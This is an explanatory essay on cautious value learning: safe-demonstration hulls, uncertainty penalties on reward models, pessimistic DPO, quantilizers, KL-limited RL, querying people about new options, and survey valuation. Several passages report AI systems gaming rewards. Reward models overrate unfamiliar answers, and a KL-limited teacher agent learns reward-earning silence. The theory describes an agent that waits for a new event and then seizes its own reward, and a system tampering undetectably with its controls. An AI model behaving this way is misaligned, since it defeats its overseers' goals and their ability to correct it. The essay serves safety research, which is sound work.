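A robot that uses inverse reward design and worst-case planning avoids lava only if its designers have chosen a suitable prior and reference point. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a cautious method that needs neither. Their learner is told that every demonstration was safe, but not what the demonstrators wanted or what limits they followed. It can still identify some new behaviour that is certain to be safe.

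### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

Suppose one person clears the table in 10 minutes with 6 litres of water, and another takes 20 minutes but uses only 2 litres. The household has limits on average time and water use, and both people keep within them. A robot that copies the first person on half its evenings and the second on the rest will average 15 minutes and 4 litres. It will also be within the limits, whatever they are, because the average of two amounts can't exceed a maximum that neither exceeds.

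More generally, let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the list of feature totals it produces on average. Each hidden limit $j$ has a set of weights $c_j$ and a maximum $b_j$, and a policy is safe if $c_j\cdot\phi(\pi) \le b_j$ for every $j$. Given safe demonstrations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, the learner accepts any policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs:

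$$\phi(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\,\phi(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i = 1$$

The proof that these policies are safe takes one line:

$$c_j\cdot\phi(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_j\cdot\phi(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, b_j = b_j$$

If each demonstration is a point in space, the accepted policies fill the region that the points enclose, which mathematicians call their convex hull.

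Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are reward functions and limits under which every demonstration is optimal but that policy breaks a limit. So a learner that accepts a policy outside the hull must be relying on something besides the demonstrations.

If *x* is a way of clearing the table that breaks a plate every evening, it lies outside the hull, because no plates are broken in any demonstration or, therefore, in any mixture of demonstrations. The household may well have a limit of zero broken plates. But a plan that includes mending the dripping tap also lies outside the hull, and a limit of zero mended taps fits the demonstrations just as well. The theorem implies only that the demonstrations can't establish that either plan is safe, not that either is unsafe.

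Some never-chosen options fall inside the hull. A third way of clearing the table that takes 15 minutes and 4 litres is acceptable even if nobody has ever used it. The number of such options depends on the features. If there are finitely many situations and actions, designers can use the frequency of each action in each situation as the features, and every cost is then a weighted sum of them. But with those features, any action that nobody has taken is outside the hull. Broader features put more options inside the hull, but the costs may no longer be weighted sums of those features. For example, suppose one person cleans the floor with a cup of bleach and another with a cup of ammonia. A bucket containing half a cup of each has the same features as alternating between the two, but it gives off toxic gas.

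A learned reward function can't always replace these limits. Suppose a robot is allowed to take a shortcut through the nursery on at most half of its trips, and the best safe policy is to take it exactly half the time. If a reward function makes this policy optimal, then always taking the shortcut is also optimal, so a robot maximising that reward could take it on every trip.

### When the safe set grows large enough

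A robot could stay safe by copying one person forever, so the method is useful only if the hull grows to include good policies for new tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that it does if the demonstrators are diverse enough. They assume that rewards, like costs, are weighted sums of the features, and that the robot's future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' aims. The true safe region then has flat sides and corners, and for any reward function, at least one corner is an optimal safe policy. Each optimal demonstrator therefore reveals a corner, and people with different aims reveal different corners.

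If the true region has at most $V$ corners, the probability that the robot falls short of the best safe policy on a new task is at most $\delta$ after

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/V)}{\ln(1-\delta/V)}$$

demonstrations. For 10 corners and a 5% chance of falling short, this is 1,057 demonstrations, and for 100 corners it is about 15,200. These are upper bounds, but the possible number of corners grows quickly with the number of features.

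A similar result holds for noisily rational demonstrators. Both results assume that people can demonstrate any safe option. An optimal demonstrator for whom *x* was the best safe option would have shown it, and a noisily rational one would have had some chance of doing so. If people don't do *x* because they lack the equipment or have never thought of it, more demonstrations won't extend the hull to include it.

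Lindner and colleagues tested the method on grids of 10 by 10 squares that had 20 goals and limited how often the robot could visit 10 of the squares. Across 100 random seeds, it consistently produced safe behaviour and approached the best safe score as demonstrations accumulated. None of three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe behaviour, although one of them was given the demonstrators' rewards. Another robot stored the demonstrators' policies and picked the best one for each task. It did as well as the new method on the original grids and with new goals. But the stored policies broke the limits when the researchers no longer replaced 20% of the robot's moves with random ones.

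They also simulated a car at a four-way junction. With about 200 demonstrations, the car scored well and stayed within the limits. It could drive straight across after seeing only left and right turns, and limits learned among defensive drivers still kept it safe among aggressive ones. With inverse reinforcement learning, the car usually avoided crashes but didn't keep to speed limits or safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. When the new method's software couldn't find a plan inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there, which was safe but scored zero.

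### Answers unlike any that people compared

For a language model, the counterpart of a never-chosen option is a response unlike any that people have compared. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then use its scores to train the language model or to select among its responses. The reward model also scores unfamiliar responses, and some of those scores will be much too high. The harder developers push for a high score, the more likely they are to end up with one of these overrated responses.

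Pessimism lowers a score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Suppose response A scores 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and response B scores 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.40. B has the higher score, but subtracting the uncertainty leaves A with 0.65 and B with 0.50, so a pessimistic learner chooses A.

Subtracting the uncertainty is only one of several rules in use. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ones are versions of a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than the learner believes, but who pays a price for departing from those beliefs. If $\kappa$ sets the price, the response's adjusted reward is

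$$\tilde r = -\kappa \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\kappa}\right]$$

where the average is over the rewards that the learner thinks possible. When $\kappa$ is very large, the adversary can do almost nothing and the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, it gives the worst case. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it simplifies to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\kappa$, a rule that developers already used with a penalty they set by trial and error.

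If the uncertainties of A and B are standard deviations, this rule gives:

| $\kappa$ | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | A |

A wins only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.39. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\kappa$ to the strength of the penalty that developers already use to keep a model close to its earlier version. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and that setting them equal is a simplification.

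The formula also explains the strange result in Liampas's method, where a square worth either 0 or 10 scored −20. Subtracting the variance is exact only for a normal distribution, and the square has just two possible values. With the full formula and the same strength of penalty ($\kappa = 0.5$), the square scores 0.35, just above its worst case of 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simpler rule when developers have only a handful of reward models to compare, because they can't estimate the shape of the distribution from so few.

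Changing both minus signs in the formula to plus signs makes it reward uncertainty, and B would then always beat A. Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a standard way of treating decisions as Bayesian inference. So being unsure about a response doesn't by itself justify lowering its score. The case for lowering it depends on the fear that a system searching for high scores will find the reward model's mistakes. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test which rule works best.

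All of these rules need a good estimate of the uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model provides only a score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates a confidence interval for each score, allowing for differences in how reliable the human judges are, and selects the response with the highest lower limit. This rule's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

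Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use uncertainty during training instead. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A useful response scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scores 20, which raises the average for the group of four responses to 9. A common training method rewards responses for scoring above the group average, so it would push the model away from the useful response. Pan and colleagues give less weight to scores that the reward model is unsure about. They calibrate its uncertainty on a separate set of responses, and their guarantee assumes that new responses resemble that set. This assumption is least likely to hold for a response unlike any that people have judged.

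### Choosing the best of many answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity directly. They study best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks one. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the ones used in training, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the answer's score. This reverses an earlier technique that rewarded game-playing agents for the same kind of error to encourage them to explore.

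They trained the predictor on a small language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had three billion parameters. They then tested the predictor on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
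|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, generating more answers eventually made the results worse, and on BigBench-Hard it left almost none correct. Adding the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement on GSM8K as steady, although their results fell 1.5 points from the peak.

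Outside the training domain, familiarity alone did better than familiarity combined with the reward model's scores, which had become so unreliable that giving them any weight made the results worse. Familiarity may have worked because these questions have definite answers and the model's typical attempts were fairly often right. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, apparently because the answer lacked the required format. The penalty could also lower the rank of a correct answer in an unusual format.

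The predictor also has to be imperfect for the method to work. Larger predictors matched the reward model's activity more closely but selected slightly fewer correct answers, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the larger predictors being too accurate on unfamiliar responses. So the penalty on an unfamiliar response depends partly on the predictor's size.

### The best option the data cover

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It can still exploit errors in what it has learned, and its responses often improve at first and then get worse as training continues. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add pessimism in three steps:

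1. Split the comparisons into several equal parts.
2. Train a separate version of the model on each part.
3. Give each response a weight based on the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, and choose responses in proportion to these weights.

Suppose three versions of a model give response A probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.22, and response B probabilities of 0.75, 0.02 and 0.05. B has the higher average, 0.27 against 0.22. Leaving aside a correction that puts the versions on a common scale, each response's weight is its lowest probability, which is 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B, so the combined model is much more likely to give A.

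In tests on two language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the trained model beat the original in 76.1% and 87.2% of cases on an automated benchmark that estimates people's preferences. The better of two earlier pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Splitting the data into too many parts made the results worse, because each version then had too little to learn from.

Barla and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their method can fall short of any other policy $\pi^*$. With $N$ comparisons, and leaving out several other factors, the shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. For a single question,

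$$C^* = \sum_a \frac{\pi^*(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}$$

where $\pi^*(a)$ is how often the other policy gives response $a$, and $\pi_{\text{data}}(a)$ is how often that response turns up in the data. The proof covers only a finite list of questions and responses, so it doesn't strictly apply to the language models in the tests.

The limit on how far a pessimistic learner can fall short of another policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. Ordinary DPO has a weaker guarantee. It requires the data to cover every policy, including terrible ones, because any response missing from the data might get a score that is much too high. A pessimistic learner can ignore bad responses that nobody has compared. If the data cover one good policy well, the learner will do nearly as well as that policy.

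But suppose the best policy always gives a single response, *x*. If *x* makes up a tenth of the data, $C^*$ is 10. If it makes up one response in a million, $C^*$ is a million, and the learner would need 100,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. If *x* never appears, $C^*$ is infinite, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the learner loses by giving a different response. The learner might still give *x*, but more comparisons of *a* and *b* wouldn't restore the guarantee.

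This limit is weaker than the convex hull limit, which rules out every policy outside the hull. In both cases, though, protecting the learner from bad options missing from its data means giving up any assurance about the good ones.

### An agent that respects precedent

An earlier paper makes the reason for this trade-off especially clear. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that receives rewards as it acts and has a mentor it can ask to act in its place. It considers a huge collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to actions and what rewards follow. At each step:

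1. The agent takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, say 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models.
3. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using one world-model and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs.
4. If the mentor's estimated result is better than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor acts instead.

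Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event. Take any event that has never happened, such as a robot breaking a plate. One world-model matches the truth until a plate breaks, then gives zero reward forever. Until a plate breaks, no observation can favour the truth over this model. If the agent considers this model, the worst-case reward for breaking a plate is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

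The designers don't have to list the events they fear, or even be able to recognise them. For the same reason, the agent can't make an exception for good events. In another world-model, all rewards drop to zero as soon as somebody mends the tap, and the agent has no evidence against that model either.

This protection requires extreme pessimism. If the agent considers world-models that hold a share $p$ of its belief, and the disaster model had a prior probability of $w$, the chance that the agent causes the event first is at most $(1-p)/w$. If $w$ is one in a million, $p$ must be at least 99.999999% to keep this chance below 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the agent would be much more confident in the true model by the time it started acting. Their agent is a mathematical ideal, and running it exactly is practical only with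 very simple collections of world-models.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit surprises is to start with behaviour people trust and allow only small departures from it. Jessica Taylor proposed an early version called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would rank the actions a trusted trader might take by how much money they are expected to make, then pick at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to how likely the trader was to take each one.

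This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the trader. If the trader had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. A smaller $q$ makes more use of the profit estimates but weakens the protection. An action the trader would never take still has zero probability, whether it would crash the market or make everyone better off.

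Developers of language models commonly use a related method. They reward a model for good responses and penalise it for departing from a reference model, measuring the departure by the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\rho$ is the reference. If the reference gives a response zero probability, any use of that response makes the penalty infinite. But the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and such a model seldom gives any response zero probability.

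*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent could exploit this. The imitator considers many hypotheses about the person it imitates. In one, the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the agent the most reward. Before the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as a sensible one, so the imitator can't rule it out. It gives the hypothesis a small probability, which is larger when the event and the reward are simpler to describe. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximising its reward while staying within a modest KL limit.

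The hypothesis is built like the disaster model in the 2020 proof. The agent in that proof considered the worst case, so a hypothesis that the data couldn't rule out kept it from doing anything new. Because the imitator averages over its hypotheses, a similar hypothesis lets the agent do something new.

More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that no matter how long the record is, a fairly simple unprecedented event is nearly always still to come, and the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly as the record gets longer.

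They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, while a KL limit on each whole conversation kept it close to Mixtral's own behaviour. With a limit of 10, the agent could always do something that Mixtral would do in only about 1 conversation in 22,000 ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$). The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made silence on both sides a reliable source of reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, and continued silence added almost none.

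Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 real conversation in 22,000 would contain such a teacher. The agent was therefore close to the imitator but not to the people the imitator copied. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral 85% of the time with a limit of 10, and 89% with a limit of 20. The models were too weak to show the full failure described in the theory, where an agent waits for a new event and then takes control of its own reward. But the experiment shows that an agent can stay close to the imitator while switching to a simple behaviour that hardly anyone would choose.

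They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If one plausible hypothesis gives *x* a 2% chance and another gives it none, an ordinary imitator that weights them equally assigns *x* 1%, while the pessimistic one assigns it zero. As long as the true hypothesis stays among the plausible ones, an agent kept close to the pessimistic imitator is at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator.

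The pessimistic imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a large language model. Barla and colleagues take a step in that direction by combining several trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

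### The charge of paralysis

Critics of cautious methods worry that a learner that avoids everything uncertain will do nothing. This can happen, as the example of the car waiting at the junction shows, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic imitator might not allow any action.

The usual reply is that the learner can hand control to a person when it has no acceptable plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's chance of asking its mentor falls towards zero and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but they give no bound on how long this takes. For the pessimistic imitator, the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so it can't keep asking frequently forever.

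A cautious agent can also do better than the person it learns from. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½, so the mentor averages ¾. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time, because it has seen both options often enough to know which gives more reward. Cohen and Hutter expect something similar in more complicated settings. People often overlook patterns that their own experience makes 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could act on them.

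These are good replies to the charge that caution prevents all useful action, but they don't help much with an option that nobody has chosen. In the coin example, the mentor had already chosen heads about half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never do anything the mentor would never do, as long as such actions aren't too hard to identify. If the mentor of a household robot has never thought of the *x* that saves an hour a week, the robot won't try it. Handing control to the mentor won't reveal *x* either, because the mentor will clear the table in the usual way. The robot would have to bring up *x* itself and ask what the mentor thinks of it.

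## Asking people about options they have never chosen

A value learner might find out in a minute whether someone would like an *x* they have never thought of by describing *x* and asking about it, whereas watching them clear the table for another year won't show this. People have opinions about many things they have never done, and most could say straight away that they don't want a robot to smash their plates and would be glad if it mended the tap.

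A question also brings *x* to the person's attention, so the learner no longer has to guess whether they noticed it. But the learner has to find useful questions among a huge number of possible ones and know how far to trust the answers. Machine learning researchers have worked mostly on finding the questions. Economists have more experience with the answers, because since the 1940s they have considered using surveys to value things that nobody can buy.

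### Judging behaviour before it happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a method called ReQueST, in which a person judges imagined behaviour before the robot does anything for real:

1. The learner explores at random, or studies existing recordings, and builds a model of what situations occur and what each action leads to.
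2. It uses the model to compose short imagined sequences of behaviour.
3. The person labels each step of a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The learner trains several neural networks to predict these labels, then composes new sequences.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the robot starts work and plans with the learned rewards.

In the second step, the learner looks for the sequence $\tau$ that solves

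$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is how probable the sequence is according to the learner's model, and $J(\tau)$ is a rough measure of how much the person's labels would teach it. The method uses four versions of $J$, and composes a separate sequence for each:

- Disagreement between the networks, which picks out behaviour the learner is unsure about.
- High predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the networks overrate.
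- Low predicted reward, which collects examples of danger.
- Distance from everything the person has labelled so far.

$\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequences must be. If it is high, the learner will rarely ask about anything unlike its data, which could rule out many never-chosen options, but if it is low, the person may not understand the sequences. In a simple navigation task, Reddy and colleagues had to set $\lambda$ to zero for the method to work. In a car racing game, the method worked best when every sequence had to follow the learner's model exactly.

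In the navigation task, the robot practised in a corner far from a trap, then started right beside it. With ReQueST, the learner correctly classified all the unsafe positions, and the robot never entered the trap. With methods that collected labels only on behaviour in the practice area, the learner got no information about the trap, and the robot failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also helped correct a mistake about the goal. The networks were trained on positions that got better towards the upper right, so they predicted high rewards beyond the goal as well. The sequences with the highest predicted reward went past the goal, and the user's labels on them corrected the error.

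The other tasks were the racing game and recognising handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after practising on 5 to 9. Across the three tasks, ReQueST performed at least twice as well as methods that used only questions about real behaviour. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation learners under practice conditions instead, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes worse.

ReQueST can generate questions about a place the robot has never been, but only if its model can represent being there. For the digits, the researchers trained the image generator on all ten, and for navigation they supplied the rules of movement. A household robot would similarly need a model of what *x* does before it could show anyone. The users were also simulated, and they labelled each step using the true reward function. The results are therefore evidence that ReQueST finds good questions, but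 they don't show whether real people would give good answers.

### Real people and a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers used the recordings to train a model that generates video of what would happen next. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips from this model and drawing a curve for each one, between −1 and 1, to show how good or bad each moment was.

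The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three, but it fell off more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors exploring the arena.

In a further test, the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new model and collected new curves. The agent was about as safe as before, although nobody in its data had gone over the edge. However, the contractors had been told to give negative scores to moments near the edge, so the test shows that people can apply a known rule to imagined behaviour. Someone asked about *x* may have no such rule and may need to work out what they want.

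The method also relies on warning signs. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until its grip opens, so there are no near misses for people to mark. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that training the model on plastic cups might help. They also acknowledge that their approach assumes people can recognise an unsafe situation, which may not hold if a future system tampers with its own controls in ways that people can't detect.

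### Choosing between reward functions

A designer can also answer questions about reward functions. Inverse reward design works from one finished proxy reward, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* has the designer choose between several imperfect ones.

In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best ticket on her practice list, a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. To find out how she feels about them, the learner asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With the first, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't have picked either flight from the full list, but her choice of the daytime one shows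 that she dislikes flying overnight.

The learner picks the question $q$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$I(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even given the person's true reward function $r$, because people make mistakes. A question is informative if its answer is hard to predict for reasons other than error.

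The value of asking about *x* therefore depends heavily on how reliable the answer is. Suppose the learner thinks *x* is equally likely to be good or bad. If the person's yes or no is right 90% of the time, the question yields 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle the matter. If it is right 60% of the time, the question yields only 0.03 bits. A learner that assumes 90% reliability when the true figure is 60% will also be overconfident. After a single yes, it will be 90% confident that *x* is good, when it should be 60% confident.

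In simulated flight shopping and navigation, the learner made better decisions in new settings when the designer answered questions than when the designer wrote one complete proxy reward function. When the researchers randomly picked small sets of reward functions for the questions, this advantage appeared after as few as five questions. But if the training environment contains no lava, the learner finds out no more about lava from the answers than it would from a complete proxy.

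Liampas gets round this by having the robot keep asking questions after deployment. The robot saves the environments it encounters and, once it has a batch, asks the designer to choose the best reward function for each. In one simulation, every new batch contained features missing from earlier ones. The learner reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The robot still has to encounter lava before anyone can answer a question about it, so it needs a cautious planner in the meantime. Both papers also used simulated designers to answer the questions.

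*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a learner that asks people for demonstrations instead of opinions. The learner keeps a range of guesses about where a forbidden region ends and finds the stretch of boundary where it is most uncertain. It then chooses a start and goal for the next demonstration so that the shortest permitted route should run along that stretch. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle, this method correctly classified at least 99.5% of sampled points as allowed or forbidden for each of three regions, compared with between 94.9% and 99.1% when the start and goal were chosen at random. The method avoids relying on what people say, but it works only for options that people can demonstrate or at least approach.

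### A price for an unspoiled coast

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Some of the damage was visible in people's behaviour, such as cancelled fishing trips. But many Americans who would never visit Prince William Sound still cared what happened to it. Economists call this passive use value, and they can't infer it from purchases because there is no market for it.

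When people have never chosen an option, researchers can ask them what they would pay for it in a hypothetical market or referendum. This method is called contingent valuation, and it was still new at the time. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, 2010) reports that only two nationally prominent studies had used it to value changes in water quality, and neither was about an oil spill at sea.

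In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe a survey that the state of Alaska paid for after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys of 720 people in total. The final interviews were face to face and lasted about 40 minutes. Interviewers spent almost half of that time explaining the spill, a programme to prevent another one like it, and how people would pay for it. They then asked each person whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a particular amount in a one-off tax.

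Carson and colleagues chose a yes-or-no vote because it gives people a reason to be honest. If the government can make everyone pay once the programme goes ahead, nobody gains by voting against their own preference at that price. When the researchers couldn't decide between two designs on other grounds, they chose the one more likely to lower the estimate. For example, they didn't show photographs of oiled birds, and they counted "don't know" as a vote against.

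The survey estimated that the American public was willing to pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill (Carson 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). That is roughly $32 for each of the 93 million or so US households at the time. A separate estimate, based on lost recreation in the Sound, was $4 million. An observer who counted only behaviour would have estimated about 1/750 of the value that people reported.

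### The dispute over the answers

Exxon sponsored a conference whose overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. In response, the US government's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) set up a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993, the panel concluded that good surveys could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", but it attached strict conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample in person, with a high response rate, and frame the question as a vote. They should describe the programme accurately, test the questionnaire thoroughly and prefer cautious designs. Afterwards, they should check that people understood the scenario and ask why they voted as they did. The Alaskan survey had already met most of these conditions.

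A robot couldn't explain every option this thoroughly. The Alaskan interviewers needed nearly 20 minutes of explanation to get one answer they were willing to use, while the contractors in the apple experiment took about 90 seconds to judge a clip. Short clips are probably enough for judging whether an agent is near a cliff, but they may not be enough for judging a new way of running a household.

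The argument continued in 2012, when the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published essays by Carson and by Jerry Hausman, who had edited the book from Exxon's conference. Hausman's essay, subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless," made three main complaints: people overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, they ask for far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers often don't vary sensibly with how much is on offer.

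Carson replies that economic theory predicts a large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept as compensation for it when it has no close substitute. Income limits what people would pay, but not the compensation they might demand. He also cites an analysis of earlier studies that found similar gaps in surveys and in real markets. In surveys that cover several things in a row, people offer less for items late in the list. Carson argues that they should, because they have already committed money to earlier items.

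These are good replies to the claim that surveys are uniquely flawed, but they don't make the learner's job much easier. Suppose someone would pay £5 to stop a robot breaking a favourite plate, but would want £20 to allow it. Both answers can be sincere, and a learner that needs a single number for a broken plate could end up with either. It might also get a lower value for *x* if it asks about ten other improvements first.

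The complaint about overstatement is easier to check, because researchers can ask one group what they would pay for something and have another group actually pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one, but the ratio was much higher in some studies.

A learner that compares people's answers with values inferred from their behaviour could rank options wrongly even if people overstate by only the median factor of 1.35. Suppose a person's behaviour shows that *a* is worth 8 to them, and they say *x* would be worth 10. Dividing 10 by 1.35 gives *x* a value of about 7.4, so *a* is better. If the learner instead asks about both options and people overstate both by the same factor, the ranking is correct without any adjustment.

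But researchers can measure the overstatement only for things people can buy. Nobody can run the same check on a coast without oil spills, or on a household option that doesn't exist yet. A learner that corrects every answer by a factor of 1.35 assumes that people exaggerate as much about unfamiliar options as about familiar ones.

### When answers and behaviour conflict

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their statements, because saying something doesn't commit a person to anything and people's answers may not predict well what they do. Businesses have sometimes reached the same view. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, point out that Netflix began with customers' ratings of films but found that data on what they watched was more useful for its business.

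Gorman and Armstrong don't think either source is enough by itself, since people often don't say what they really want and often act against it. They illustrate the second problem with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from 1,000. Each simulated user has five tastes and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the service used all ten to pick videos that users would finish, they finished 77% of them but would have been better off doing something else. When it picked the videos that best matched their tastes, they finished only 46% but were better off than if they hadn't watched. Gorman and Armstrong assumed that giving in to a cliffhanger has no value, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

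There is better evidence from social media. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

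Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so judging by time spent, they prefer it.

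Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. People may therefore sincerely ask for a feed that reinforces what they already believe, and a learner that relies on their answers will provide it.

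A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the conflict depends on the kind of behaviour. It surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and measured the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's stated values.

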